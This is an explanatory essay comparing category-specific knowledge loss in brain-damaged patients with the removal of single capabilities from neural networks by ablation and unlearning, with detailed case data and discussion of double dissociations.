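# What selective brain lesions reveal about removing single capabilities from neural networks

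## What do a brain lesion and the removal of a capability from a network have in common?

Brain damage occasionally destroys most of a person's knowledge of one category of things, such as animals and plants, but spares most of their knowledge of another, such as tools and furniture. Neuropsychologists call this a category-specific impairment. An early and well-documented case is J.B.R., a 23-year-old electronics student who fell ill in 1980 with herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. Warrington and Shallice (1984), in *Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, report that he defined a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers" but, when asked to define a parrot, said only "don't know". Across long lists of words and pictures, he did worse with living things than with nonliving things.

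Developers of artificial neural networks now try to cause a comparable loss on purpose. They take a trained language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, and try to remove one capability, such as expert knowledge of dangerous viruses, without affecting the rest. In both cases, the question is what else is lost along with that capability. Research on patients has produced several competing answers for the brain. Applying any of them to a network means reasoning by analogy, and how far to trust the analogy depends partly on how similar the two kinds of damage are and how similarly they are measured.

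### How to find out what a patient still knows

The knowledge in question is semantic memory, or general knowledge. *Frontotemporal dementias*, a review of a family of degenerative brain diseases, describes it as knowledge about words, objects, people and sounds. An example is knowing that a parrot is a bird that can imitate speech. Psychologists treat memory of events, such as seeing a parrot in a neighbour's kitchen last Sunday, separately.

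Examiners cannot inspect semantic memory directly, so they rely on tasks such as picture naming, in which the patient looks at a drawing and says what it shows. Failure is ambiguous because the patient may see the drawing poorly, not know what the object is, or know what it is but be unable to find the word.

In a definition task, the patient hears a word, with no picture, and explains what it means. Warrington and Shallice asked three independent judges to score the explanations leniently. An answer passed if it gave reasonable evidence that the patient had the core of the concept, and the judges made allowances for trouble in finding words. They gave no credit for the broad class alone, such as "plant" for a daffodil. When patients described pictures, the judges also ignored visible features, such as a tail or legs.

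In word-picture matching, the patient hears a word and picks the matching picture from a set, without having to speak. In Warrington and Shallice's version, each set held five animals, five foods or five objects, so a guess had a one-in-five chance of being right, and knowing only that a parrot is an animal didn't help. Each set stayed in place for twenty trials, four for each word in mixed order. The analysis separated the items a patient got right all four times from those with any error.

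*Concepts and Categories*, a 2009 review by Mahon and Caramazza, explains why patients should be tested on several tasks. A patient who fails on animals only when looking at pictures may have a fault in vision, and one who fails only when speaking may have a fault in producing words. If the patient fails however the question is presented and however the answer is given, including on spoken questions such as "Does a whale have legs?", the problem is at least partly in the knowledge itself. The Cambridge Semantic Battery, for example, as described in *Emotion and location cues bias conceptual retrieval*, uses the same 64 items for picture naming, word-picture matching and two tests of which things go together, one with words and one with pictures. A difference in scores between tasks therefore cannot come from a difference in the items.

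The choice of items matters just as much when researchers compare categories. People read the word "car" far more often than "flamingo", so a list of common objects and uncommon animals would make almost anyone with brain damage look worse on animals. Warrington and Shallice therefore balanced their lists, as far as they could, for how often the words occur in print, and in one experiment they also accounted for how familiar people find the pictures.

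### Single cases and dissociations

Much of this research uses the single-case method, in which researchers study one patient in depth, on many tasks, and compare the results with those of healthy people. Averaging over a group of patients can hide the pattern a researcher is looking for because, as Damasceno (2010) points out in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, natural lesions (damage to part of the brain) differ from patient to patient in size, distribution and effects. For example, if one patient identifies 10 per cent of living things and 90 per cent of nonliving things, and a second has the opposite scores, their average is 50 per cent on both, which looks like a general loss of knowledge and describes neither patient.

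A compromise is the case series, in which several patients take the same tests and researchers keep each patient's results separate. Nickels, Howard and Best (2012), in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, defend both case series and single-case studies, but warn that a striking result from one patient may reflect an unusual strategy on one of the tasks or a bad day. The pattern therefore has to be robust and reappear on retesting.

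With a single patient, the comparison with healthy people needs its own statistics. Ferreira-Correia, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations*, use a method that Crawford and Howell published in 1998. It compares the patient's score *x* with the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of *n* matched healthy people:

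*t* = (*x* − *m*) / (*s* × √((*n* + 1) / *n*))

The square root is there because *n* people give only an estimate of what healthy people in general can do. It widens the margin by nearly 10 per cent with five controls and by less than 2 per cent with thirty. Small control groups are a weakness of the literature. Damasceno notes that many single-case studies have had only five to ten controls, and cites a recommendation of twenty to thirty.

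A dissociation is a pattern in which a patient does very badly on one task and normally, or at least much better, on another. *Social-semantic knowledge in frontotemporal dementia and after anterior temporal lobe resection* sets out the two grades that researchers distinguish. In a classical dissociation, the patient scores below healthy controls on only one task. In a strong dissociation, the patient scores below them on both tasks, but much further below on one. In either case, the gap between the patient's two scores must be significantly larger than the gap in healthy people, who also do better on some tasks than on others.

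Mahon and Caramazza conclude from a dissociation only that if one process can fail while another continues, the first was not causally involved in the second. Even this conclusion requires caution when only one patient shows the pattern, because the impaired task may have been the harder of the two, and a damaged brain may fail hard tasks before easy ones.

To rule out difficulty as the explanation, researchers usually look for a double dissociation, in which one patient loses A and keeps B, and another loses B and keeps A. Living things cannot be both harder and easier than nonliving things on the same materials, so difficulty alone cannot explain both J.B.R.'s pattern and its reverse. Warrington and McCarthy had described a reverse case, V.E.R., in 1983. Researchers disagree about whether a double dissociation also proves that the brain has separate parts for the two abilities.

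### What there is to damage in a network

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, usually in layers. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight that sets the strength of that connection, adds up the results and passes on a transformed total. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the network's output moves closer to the right answer, which for a language model is the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Whatever the model learns about parrots during training is stored in the weights. When the model processes a sentence about parrots, this knowledge appears as a pattern of activity across many units, most of which also take part in the patterns for other things. Researchers call this a distributed representation, and it is why nobody can expect to find a parrot unit and delete it. Even small models have a great many components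 to search. The models trained for *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) have 254 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, in 16 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and 4,096 further units.

Ablation is the closest counterpart to a brain lesion. The researcher sets the values of chosen units, connections or attention heads to zero and repeats the earlier tests on the network. Restoring the old values completely undoes the damage. Researchers often use the medical term and call this lesioning the network.

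### Why developers want to remove a single capability

Much expert knowledge is dual use, meaning it can serve good or bad ends. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a 2026 post by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives the example of virology, which can help people create vaccines or design deadly pathogens. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they screen inputs and outputs. But these measures leave the knowledge in the model, and a determined attacker may find a way to extract it, which they could not do if the model lacked the knowledge.

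Dangerous material is hard to keep out of the enormous collections of web text that language models learn from. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that labelling harmful passages at that scale is expensive, and that even a little mislabelled text could give a large model a dangerous capability. *ConceptGuard* (2026) makes a similar point about developers who have limited control over the data and can only remove knowledge afterwards. Filtering also withholds the same knowledge from every user, though a vetted biosecurity laboratory may need virology that others should not have. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) observe in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that training a separate frontier model for each kind of customer would cost far too much.

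Anthropic has already experimented with selective reduction in a commercial model. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it disclosed that during training it had tried to "differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity ability, while promoting its gains in software engineering. The two skills have a good deal in common, so it is difficult to reduce one without weakening the other.

### Unlearning, and what counts as damage

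Unlearning is further training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model and keep everything else. In the standard set-up, which *ConceptGuard* summarises, the developer starts with a trained model, a forget set containing the knowledge to remove, and a retain set of material on which the model should perform as well as before. Many procedures raise the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. The developer then checks how thoroughly the target knowledge has been removed and how useful the model still is.

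Collateral damage is any loss of knowledge or ability that the intervention was not meant to cause. Wybitul and colleagues put a number on it. For each text they compute the model's loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A good prediction costs little and a bad one a lot. They then take the change from before to after unlearning:

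Δℓ = ℓ(after) − ℓ(before)

A large Δℓ on the forget set means that unlearning has worked, at least on this measure, and any rise on the retain set is unwanted damage. The same paper distinguishes two properties of a network that might affect the amount of damage. Localisation concerns where in the parameters a piece of knowledge resides. Entanglement is the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share representations or parameters.

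Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, point out that the forget target is a limited set of facts, whereas the things to preserve include every fact outside it, which are too many to list in full. Any actual retain set is therefore a sample. For this reason, Wybitul and colleagues keep a third set, on adjacent topics, for testing only. When the target is biology, this set contains articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. Similarly, an examiner who finds that a patient cannot identify animals goes on to test plants and foods.

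What counts as damage also depends on the meaning of "unlearning", which is disputed. In the strict sense, which *Position* (2026) defends, a model has unlearned some data only if it is roughly equivalent to a model that never trained on them. If the biology texts also taught the model some chemistry, strict unlearning must remove that chemistry too, and its loss is a correct result. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses a looser sense, in which the two sets are examples of unwanted and wanted capabilities and need not come from the training data. If chemistry is among the wanted capabilities, its loss is collateral damage. The looser sense fits the patients better, since nobody compares J.B.R.'s knowledge with what he would have known if he had never come across an animal.

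### The two kinds of damage side by side

In both cases, researchers test what remains after a system that holds knowledge is damaged. This shared method does not by itself give any reason to think that brains and language models store knowledge in the same way.

| | Brain lesion | Removal from a network |
|---|---|---|
| What suffers the damage | Brain tissue, often in several regions and the fibres between them | In ablation, chosen units, connections or components; in unlearning, whichever weights the training changes |
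| Who chooses the site | Nobody, in illness or accident; a surgeon, for medical reasons, in an operation | In ablation, the researcher; in unlearning, the researcher chooses the subject and the training procedure largely settles the site |
| Is there a measurement from before the damage? | Rarely; examiners estimate the earlier level | Yes, on the same tests and the same network |
| How do researchers check spared abilities? | Tests of intelligence, perception, language and other categories, against healthy controls | Loss or accuracy on the retain set, on adjacent subjects and on general tests |
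| Does recovery follow? | Often in part, as the brain heals and reorganises | Not by itself; further training or restored weights can bring abilities back |

Patient evidence is weakest on the choice of site, because researchers cannot produce lesions in people for an experiment. *The Value of Patient Registries to Advance Basic and Translational Research* lists this limit among the traditional criticisms of single cases. Damage from a virus or a blocked artery does not follow the boundaries between functions, so a patient may lose two abilities together because they depend on each other, or only because they rely on neighbouring brain areas. In a network, ablation lets a researcher damage either place alone and compare the effects. Unlearning gives less control over the site, because the researcher chooses a subject to remove rather than a place to damage.

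Without a measurement from before the illness, researchers also have to guess how able the patient once was. Another of Warrington and Shallice's patients, S.B.Y., was a naval officer and engineer who scored just within the average range on intelligence tests. They assumed that he had once been at least high average, a reasonable guess given his career, and so read the scores as a sign of some general decline. A network can be tested both before and after a capability is removed, so its earlier performance doesn't have to be guessed.

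A brain also keeps changing after a lesion, whereas a network's remaining weights stay the same after an ablation until someone trains the network again. All four of Warrington and Shallice's patients had partly recovered by the time they were tested, and Damasceno stresses that a lesion's symptoms change as other regions of the brain adjust. A patient's scores therefore reflect both the damage and the brain's later adjustment to it.

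## What did patients with category-specific loss lose, and what did they keep?

J.B.R. was one of four survivors of herpes simplex encephalitis whom Warrington and Shallice studied. The others were S.B.Y., the 48-year-old naval officer, and two housewives, K.B., aged 60, and I.N.G., aged 44. Brain scans of all four showed damage mainly in the temporal lobes on both sides. The researchers chose these patients because clinical examinations had suggested that they had more trouble with living things than with objects. Reports of category-specific loss went back at least to 1946, when J. M. Nielsen described one person who did worse with objects and another who did worse with living things. But most early evidence was anecdotal, and few researchers had measured the difference.

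### Living things, foods and objects

In the central experiment, J.B.R. and S.B.Y. saw 96 coloured pictures, 48 of animals and plants alternating with 48 of objects such as a kettle, a violin and a submarine. Each patient named each picture or described what it showed, and later heard the 96 names and defined them. For the spoken names, the researchers also recorded how often the patient knew at least the broad class, such as "plant".

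| | Living things | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| J.B.R., identified from pictures | 6% | 90% |
| J.B.R., identified from spoken words | 8% | 79% |
| J.B.R., broad class known from spoken words | 90% | 94% |
| S.B.Y., identified from pictures | 0% | 75% |
| S.B.Y., identified from spoken words | 0% | 52% |
| S.B.Y., broad class known from spoken words | 75% | 85% |

J.B.R.'s 6 per cent is three pictures out of 48. His definitions of objects were short but mostly to the point. He defined a torch as a "hand-held light", but a snail as "an insect animal". S.B.Y. defined an umbrella as an "object used to protect you from water that comes", but he called a wasp a "bird that flies" and said that holly is "what you drink". He described a spider as a person looking for things on behalf of a country, apparently confusing the word with "spy".

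Both men usually still knew the broad class an item belonged to. J.B.R. could say that a daffodil is a plant, but not what sets it apart from other plants. Most of what he had lost was this finer knowledge.

S.B.Y.'s results also depended on what counted as a correct answer. He could not name any of the 48 pictured objects, although his descriptions showed he recognised three quarters of them. If the researchers had accepted only names, he would have scored zero on both lists, and the difference between his scores would have disappeared.

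J.B.R. performed similarly on a new set of words. Twice in one day, he tried to define the names of 40 living things and 40 objects, matched for how common the words are. He identified 15 per cent of the living things the first time and 10 per cent the second, against 85 and 75 per cent of the objects. The few living things he identified all had common names.

He had trouble with foods as well. Shown pictures of 30 foods and 30 objects, he identified 20 per cent of the foods and 87 per cent of the objects. With spoken names, the figures were 30 and 77 per cent. To check whether foods were simply harder to describe, Warrington and Shallice showed him 20 real foods and 20 real objects and asked him to mime a suitable action for each. He succeeded with 20 per cent of the foods and 65 per cent of the objects, so difficulty in finding words cannot explain the gap. However, the researchers scored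 the mimes themselves, without the independent judges they used for the definitions.

The researchers also tested whether unfamiliarity could explain S.B.Y.'s losses. He looked at 100 drawings of things that other people had already rated for familiarity. He identified 13 per cent of the animals, 25 per cent of the foods and 60 per cent of the objects, and the advantage for objects remained after a statistical adjustment for familiarity and word frequency. In a side study, healthy people rated foods as the most familiar kind of item for a given word frequency, so unfamiliarity can't easily explain his loss of foods.

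K.B. and I.N.G. could not give coherent definitions, so they did only the word-picture matching test, where chance is 20 per cent. K.B. scored 45 per cent on animals, 55 on foods and 85 on objects. I.N.G. scored 80, 85 and 97 per cent, a smaller gap. J.B.R. took the same test in 1983, three years after his illness, and scored 67, 60 and 98 per cent. He did far better on animals in this test than when he had to describe them. The test was easier, since he only had to choose among five pictures from books for young children, but his score shows that he still knew something about many animals.

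### J.B.R.'s profile over 26 categories

Before these experiments, clinicians suspected a problem with animals, plants and foods. To test a wider range, Warrington and Shallice took 26 categories from published lists and chose 12 fairly common members of each. They asked J.B.R. and a healthy person of the same age and occupation to define all 312 words. The table gives the number correct out of 12.

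| Category | J.B.R. | Healthy person | Category | J.B.R. | Healthy person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 10 | 12 | Science | 5 | 11 |
| Dwellings | 10 | 11 | Metals | 4 | 6 |
| Furniture | 10 | 11 | Insects | 3 | 10 |
| Kitchen utensils | 10 | 12 | Drinks | 2 | 11 |
| Occupations | 10 | 11 | Cloth | 2 | 8 |
| Body parts | 10 | 11 | Musical instruments | 2 | 12 |
| Vehicles | 10 | 9 | Diseases | 1 | 9 |
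| Sports | 9 | 9 | Fish | 1 | 9 |
| Weather | 9 | 9 | Precious stones | 1 | 8 |
| Crimes | 8 | 9 | Flowers | 0 | 7 |
| Earth formations | 8 | 12 | Fruit | 0 | 9 |
| Tools | 8 | 11 | Trees | 0 | 8 |
| Animals | 6 | 11 | Vegetables | 0 | 11 |

Some of these lists contained rarer words than others, so the researchers used J.B.R.'s results on a separate list of 323 words to work out what he would have scored if only word frequency mattered. For example, he had defined 58 per cent of the rare words on that list, so each equally rare word in a category added 0.58 to that category's expected score. His expected score for fruit was 7.7, but he scored 0. He scored significantly below expectation in every category in the right half of the table except science, and in none in the left half. He averaged about 80 per cent on his ten best categories and under 10 per cent on his ten worst, with few scores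 in between.

J.B.R.'s losses did not exactly follow the line between living and nonliving things. He lost knowledge of musical instruments, cloth and precious stones, which are nonliving, along with fish and flowers. Metals are a weaker example, because even the healthy person defined only 6 of the 12. J.B.R. could still define 10 of 12 body parts, though these belong to living things. Warrington and Shallice suggested that people tell cloths and precious stones apart mainly by their sensory qualities, as they do animals, but they regarded musical instruments and body parts as anomalies that needed further study.

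J.B.R.'s score on animals is also surprising, because he is a standard example of someone who lost his knowledge of them. He defined half of the animals in the 26-category test, which was not significantly below the expected 9.5. The choice of words is a likely reason, since this test used fairly common members of each category, whereas the earlier set of 48 living things included items such as the flamingo, lizard, crocus and foxglove.

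Other patients have since shown the same odd groupings. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* (Gainotti, 2015) lists six reports of patients who had trouble with musical instruments as well as living things, and ten of patients who had trouble with body parts as well as artefacts, meaning objects people make. Critics attribute these groupings to badly matched lists, since instruments may be less familiar than other artefacts and people may learn their names later. But Gainotti cites Dixon and colleagues, who controlled for familiarity, word frequency and the complexity of the pictures and still found that instruments differed from other artefacts. Better matching may therefore remove some of the exceptions, but probably not all.

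### How much else the patients had lost

All four patients had severe amnesia. They could not remember recent events and did not know the date or where they were. In a recognition test, J.B.R. got 29 of 50 words and 30 of 50 faces right, which is no better than guessing. Warrington and Shallice argue that amnesia did not cause the loss of knowledge about living things, because other patients lose a great deal of general knowledge without becoming severely amnesic. Amnesia that erased only what the patients had learned late in life would not explain the loss either, because people do not learn the names of foods later than the names of objects.

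K.B. and I.N.G. had also lost much of their speech. K.B. could name only one of 15 common objects, and I.N.G. said little beyond stock phrases. On intelligence tests, where the population average is 100, J.B.R. scored 101 on the verbal part and 103 on the non-verbal part in August 1980. I.N.G. scored only 70 and 58. During the acute phase of the illness, three of the four had eaten or drunk indiscriminately, including things that were not food.

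J.B.R. and S.B.Y. were impaired even on objects. In a test of 40 simple drawings, mostly of objects, J.B.R. identified 68 per cent and S.B.Y. about 50 per cent, while any healthy adult should identify nearly all of them. Because both patients scored poorly on both kinds of thing, their pattern is a strong dissociation rather than a classical one.

J.B.R. and S.B.Y. still spoke fluently and grammatically and could name colours and letters. They also did well on tests of perception. J.B.R., for example, matched photographs of objects taken from ordinary and unusual angles without error in 20 trials, so poor eyesight cannot explain his trouble with pictures of animals.

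S.B.Y. could also define abstract words better than concrete ones, which refer to things people can see or touch. Among uncommon words, he could define 94 per cent of the abstract ones but only 50 per cent of the concrete ones. He explained malice as "to show bad will against somebody", but thought that ink was something to put on food. J.B.R., who had the same illness and nearly the same loss for living things, showed no significant difference between abstract and concrete words.

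### Patients who lost artefacts

V.E.R. and Y.O.T. had the opposite pattern. Large strokes in the left half of the brain had left both with global dysphasia, a severe loss of the ability to speak and to understand speech. The examiners therefore used matching tests, in which the patient only had to point. Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, report that when matching spoken words to pictures, V.E.R. scored 86 per cent on animals, 96 on flowers and 63 on objects. Y.O.T. scored 86 per cent on both animals and flowers and 67 on objects.

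Y.O.T.'s difficulty with objects went beyond words. Both patients understood speech poorly and might have lost only the words for objects, so she took a second test without words. She matched different-looking pictures of the same kind of thing, scoring 100 per cent on animals and 69 per cent on objects.

J.B.R.'s scores of 6 and 90 per cent came from a definitions test, so they can't be compared directly with these gaps. On word-picture matching, J.B.R. scored 31 points higher for objects than for animals. V.E.R. scored 23 points higher for animals than for objects, and Y.O.T. scored 19 points higher. The reverse pattern is still somewhat weaker in these two patients, but by much less than J.B.R.'s definition scores would suggest.

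Warrington and McCarthy (1987), in *Categories of knowledge*, found that Y.O.T.'s losses varied within broad categories as well as between them. She seemed, for instance, to have kept good knowledge of very large outdoor objects such as bridges and windmills. It is therefore only approximately true that she lost knowledge of nonliving things, or that J.B.R. lost knowledge of living things.

### How common each pattern is

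A 2003 review by Erminio Capitani and colleagues counted 61 published cases with a greater loss for living things and 18 with a greater loss for artefacts. Mahon and Caramazza put the total at more than one hundred reported cases by 2009. These figures do not measure how often brain damage causes either pattern, because researchers publish the patients they find unusual. The ratio of more than three to one may also exaggerate the real difference. Large left-hemisphere strokes often take away speech, as they did from V.E.R. and Y.O.T., and an examiner could easily overlook a selective loss in someone who can hardly speak.

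Some patients have narrower losses, mainly for animals, for fruit and vegetables, or for other people. *Category-specific naming deficit following cerebral infarction* (Hart, Berndt and Caramazza, 1985) describes an early example, a stroke patient who consistently failed to name fruits and vegetables but did normally on a large set of other tests of words and their meanings. The patient may still have known what the fruits and vegetables were, despite being unable to name them.

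Among patients with uneven losses within the living category, men and women tend to lose different things. In a review of published cases, Gainotti found that 18 of the 19 patients with a selective loss for fruit and vegetables were men, while seven of the nine with a greater loss for animals were women. J.B.R. fits this pattern, since he defined half of the animals but none of the flowers, fruit, trees or vegetables. Gainotti attributes the difference to familiarity, because in these patients' generations women did most of the cooking and men most of the hunting. Tests of healthy people support this explanation. Older men and women differ in which categories they know best, but two studies found no such difference among younger people. If Gainotti is right, a patient's profile after brain damage partly reflects what that person knew well before it.

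### Causes and lesion sites

The two broad patterns tend to follow different kinds of damage. Patients who lose knowledge of living things have usually had herpes simplex encephalitis, which injures the front and lower parts of both temporal lobes. Patients who lose knowledge of artefacts typically have damage in the left hemisphere, often from a stroke. Gainotti locates the critical areas in the lower parts of the left frontal and parietal lobes and the middle of the left temporal lobe.

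Farah and McClelland list exceptions, including cases of living-thing loss after head injury and in a degenerative brain disease. In three of their cases, the known damage was only on the left side. Both patterns can therefore involve damage to the left temporal lobe, though usually to different parts of it.

Studies of surgical patients provide a useful check because the patients are selected for having had an operation, not for an unusual pattern of loss. In a temporal lobectomy, surgeons remove part of one temporal lobe, usually to treat epilepsy. Gainotti cites two groups of these patients who had disproportionate difficulty naming living things. This supports the link with the temporal lobes, although the evidence comes only from naming.

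A loss of this kind can last for decades. In *Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming*, Panis, Torfs and colleagues (2017) studied GA, a 57-year-old former professional musician who had caught herpes simplex encephalitis in 1990. The infection had damaged both temporal lobes and spread into the frontal lobes, particularly on the left. In earlier tests, he was somewhat impaired at naming artefacts and strongly impaired at naming natural things. Unlike J.B.R., he did not lose musical instruments along with living things, perhaps because he had worked with instruments throughout his career.

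Panis and colleagues showed GA outlines of objects that began as scattered fragments, with a tenth of the contour visible, and became complete over ten steps. In 43 per cent of trials he could not identify the object even from the complete outline. The researchers argue that part of his difficulty arises while he is still recognising the shape, because stored knowledge of what things look like normally helps a person assemble the fragments. On this view, a loss that looks like missing knowledge of animals may also involve a fault in how vision and memory interact.

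## When does a selective loss show that the brain or network has a separate part?

J.B.R. could explain what a briefcase is but not what a parrot is. His illness may have damaged a separate part of the brain that knowledge of living things depends on. Alternatively, the living things in the tests may have been harder, or damage to a single system with no separate parts may happen to impair knowledge of one category more than another. Researchers have to exclude these last two explanations before they can infer a separate part.

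### Were the living things harder?

Many studies of category-specific impairment used line drawings from Snodgrass and Vanderwart (1980), who also published ratings of each drawing's familiarity and complexity. These ratings let other researchers check whether the living and nonliving items were equally hard. Stewart, Parkin and Hunkin (1992) were among those who argued that living things tend to be less familiar, have rarer names and look more complex. When Funnell and Sheridan (1992) matched living and nonliving items for familiarity, word frequency and name agreement (how consistently healthy people give a picture the same name), one patient's disproportionate trouble with living things disappeared.

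Living things also look more alike than man-made objects do. Many four-legged animals have similar outlines, whereas a kettle looks nothing like a violin. In *A spurious category-specific visual agnosia for living things*, Gaffan and Heywood (1993) showed healthy people line drawings very briefly and found that they made more errors with living things. They then trained monkeys to tell the same drawings apart for food, and the monkeys also made many more errors with living things. Rare names cannot explain the monkeys' errors, because monkeys don't know the names of the things drawn. Gaffan and Heywood concluded that a general weakness in vision could look like a selective loss of the ability to recognize living things.

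The explanation that patients confuse the drawings fits those who fail with pictures, but it does not easily account for J.B.R., who did just as badly with living things when he heard only their names.

Farah, McMullen and Meyer (1991), in *Can recognition of living things be selectively impaired?*, had already examined several of these factors together in two people who had trouble recognising things by sight after head injuries. They used regression to estimate how much each factor contributed to the errors and check whether category still made a difference. The factors included visual complexity, similarity between items, and how specific an answer each item called for, since an examiner may expect "robin" for a bird but accept "chair" for any chair. Both patients were still disproportionately bad at recognising living things, even after adjustment for these factors. Regression can adjust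 only for factors that somebody has measured, but these were the main alternative explanations.

It is not clear that living things are harder for healthy people. Låg and colleagues (2006) note that the early studies that found a disadvantage for living things used less well-matched items than later studies did. *When Is Category Specific in Alzheimer's Disease?* (2004) cites several experiments in which healthy people named living things better than nonliving things. If healthy people normally do better with living things on matched items, a patient who does worse with them has lost more than the raw scores suggest, and a patient who does slightly worse with nonliving things may have no selective loss. Difficulty probably explains some of the published cases, but it does not explain all of them.

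### Why the reverse pattern matters

A single dissociation, in which a person loses one ability but keeps another, proves little about whether the two abilities depend on separate parts. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) illustrates this with a person who has an injured knee and may be able to walk but not run. Walking and running depend on the same knee, but running demands more of it. Similarly, a patient who fails on animals but succeeds on tools may have damage to a single store of knowledge from which animals are harder to retrieve.

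The scores in this table are invented to show what a second patient adds.

| Invented patient | Living things, % correct | Nonliving things, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 90 |
| B | 85 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 5 |

Suppose that all three patients rely on one store, that damage leaves each of them with some amount *r* of it, and that a larger *r* never lowers either score. Patient A's scores alone fit this theory, since living things may just need more of the store. But B does better than A on living things, so B must have the larger *r*, and A does better than B on nonliving things, so A must have the larger *r*. The scores of A and B together therefore contradict the theory, whichever category is harder.

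Patient C also does better with living things than with nonliving things, which seems to reverse A's pattern. But C scores below A on both. A single store can explain this if C has less of it left, and if knowledge of nonliving things survives moderate damage but collapses under severe damage. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) discusses this kind of false double dissociation, which the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called a resource artefact. Two patients rule it out only if each does significantly better than the other on one of the two tasks.

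Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, produced a resource artefact in a small artificial network. The network learned regular items, which followed a rule, and exceptions, which did not. Some of the exceptions appeared in training twenty times as often as some of the regular items. As damage increased, the network first did better on the frequent exceptions, then on the rarer regular items. Two copies of the same network with different amounts of damage would therefore have opposite strengths.

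The real patients do show the crossover. On word-picture matching, V.E.R. scored 19 percentage points higher than J.B.R. on animals, and J.B.R. scored 35 points higher than V.E.R. on objects. These scores come from separate studies, so comparing the two patients is less reliable than comparing categories within each patient. Even so, only large differences between the tests could account for both gaps.

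### Opposite losses from one network

A crossover rules out a single store of the kind described above. Researchers usually go on to infer that the brain has separate modules, components that each do a particular job and can fail fairly independently, but a crossover can also occur without a module for each category. Davies repeats an example of Shallice's in which one patient cannot see things 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but sees well at 15 degrees, and another has the opposite problem. This is a double dissociation, yet both patients have damage to the same continuous map of the visual field.

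*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) reports a less obvious example, a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words in an artificial network that pronounces words by way of their meaning. Two patients with reading disorders had shown the same dissociation. According to Bullinaria, C.A.V. could read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete words, while P.W. could read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete words.

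The network had 32 units for letters, which sent activity through 10 hidden units to 98 units for features of meaning. Further layers turned the meaning into speech sounds. Ten "clean-up" units exchanged activity with the meaning units and moved a roughly correct set of features towards a word's exact meaning. The network learned 40 words, and the concrete words had more features than the abstract ones. No part of the network was reserved for either kind of word.

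When Plaut removed connections between the letter units and the hidden units, the damage mainly impaired the reading of abstract words. Removing connections with the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. Bullinaria explains that the network relied more on the clean-up units for concrete words, which have many features, and more on the direct route from the letters for abstract words. Both sets of connections contributed to reading both kinds of word, but to different degrees.

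These were only the usual results, and Malharin and colleagues report that random damage to either place could produce either loss. Patients with opposite losses might therefore have damage to different places that are each partly specialised, or different damage to the same place.

Plaut's network is a counterexample to the general rule that a double dissociation always implies separate modules, and it refutes that rule whether or not it resembles a brain. Any claim that something similar happened in C.A.V. or J.B.R. rests on analogy.

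Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network with no hidden layer. Its 51 letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units, which also connected to each other. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words until both kinds were about equally accurate, made ten copies of each network, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meaning, most of the 100 copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. When they damaged the connections among the meaning units, nearly all the copies did worse on concrete words. So damage to the same set of connections produced opposite losses in different copies only when it was to the connections from letters to meaning.

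The standard for a dissociation in this experiment was low. The researchers measured how far each output was from the correct meaning and counted a network as showing a dissociation if its output was further off for one kind of word, however small the difference. They note that no network differed greatly from the rest. Many of these networks would probably not meet the statistical standard that researchers apply to patients.

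### Rare cases and chance

In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (1998), Juola and Plunkett tested how much the outcome varies when the amount of damage stays the same. They used a network that had learned to form the plurals of 2,280 English nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs. They removed a random 3 per cent of its connections, recorded the damage to regular and irregular words, and restored the network, 1,065 times in all.

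Before damage, the network was correct on 99 per cent of regular nouns, 97 per cent of regular verbs, 90 per cent of irregular verbs and 77 per cent of irregular nouns, so Juola and Plunkett expressed each later score as a percentage of the score before damage. All the lesions were the same size and were made to the same network. Most did moderate harm, a few did very little and a few did a great deal. Scores on the different kinds of word were only loosely correlated, so some lesions mostly spared irregular nouns and badly harmed regular verbs, while others did the opposite.

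Some of this variation comes from the small number of irregular nouns. The undamaged network got only 20 of them right, so losing one lowered the score by 5 percentage points. But opposite losses also appeared between regular nouns and regular verbs, which numbered in the hundreds or thousands, so the small test set cannot explain all of the variation.

Juola and Plunkett compare the extreme lesions with the patients who reach the journals. A neurologist sees many people with head injuries, most of whom have no interesting pattern of loss, and writes up the exception. A simple calculation shows how far this could mislead. Suppose, as an invented example, that one random lesion in a hundred causes a striking loss of ability A alone and another one in a hundred causes a striking loss of ability B alone. The probability of finding at least one of each among *n* lesions is

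1 − 2 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.98ⁿ

which is about 40 per cent for 100 lesions and 90 per cent for 300. A researcher who reported only the best example of each would seem to have a convincing double dissociation.

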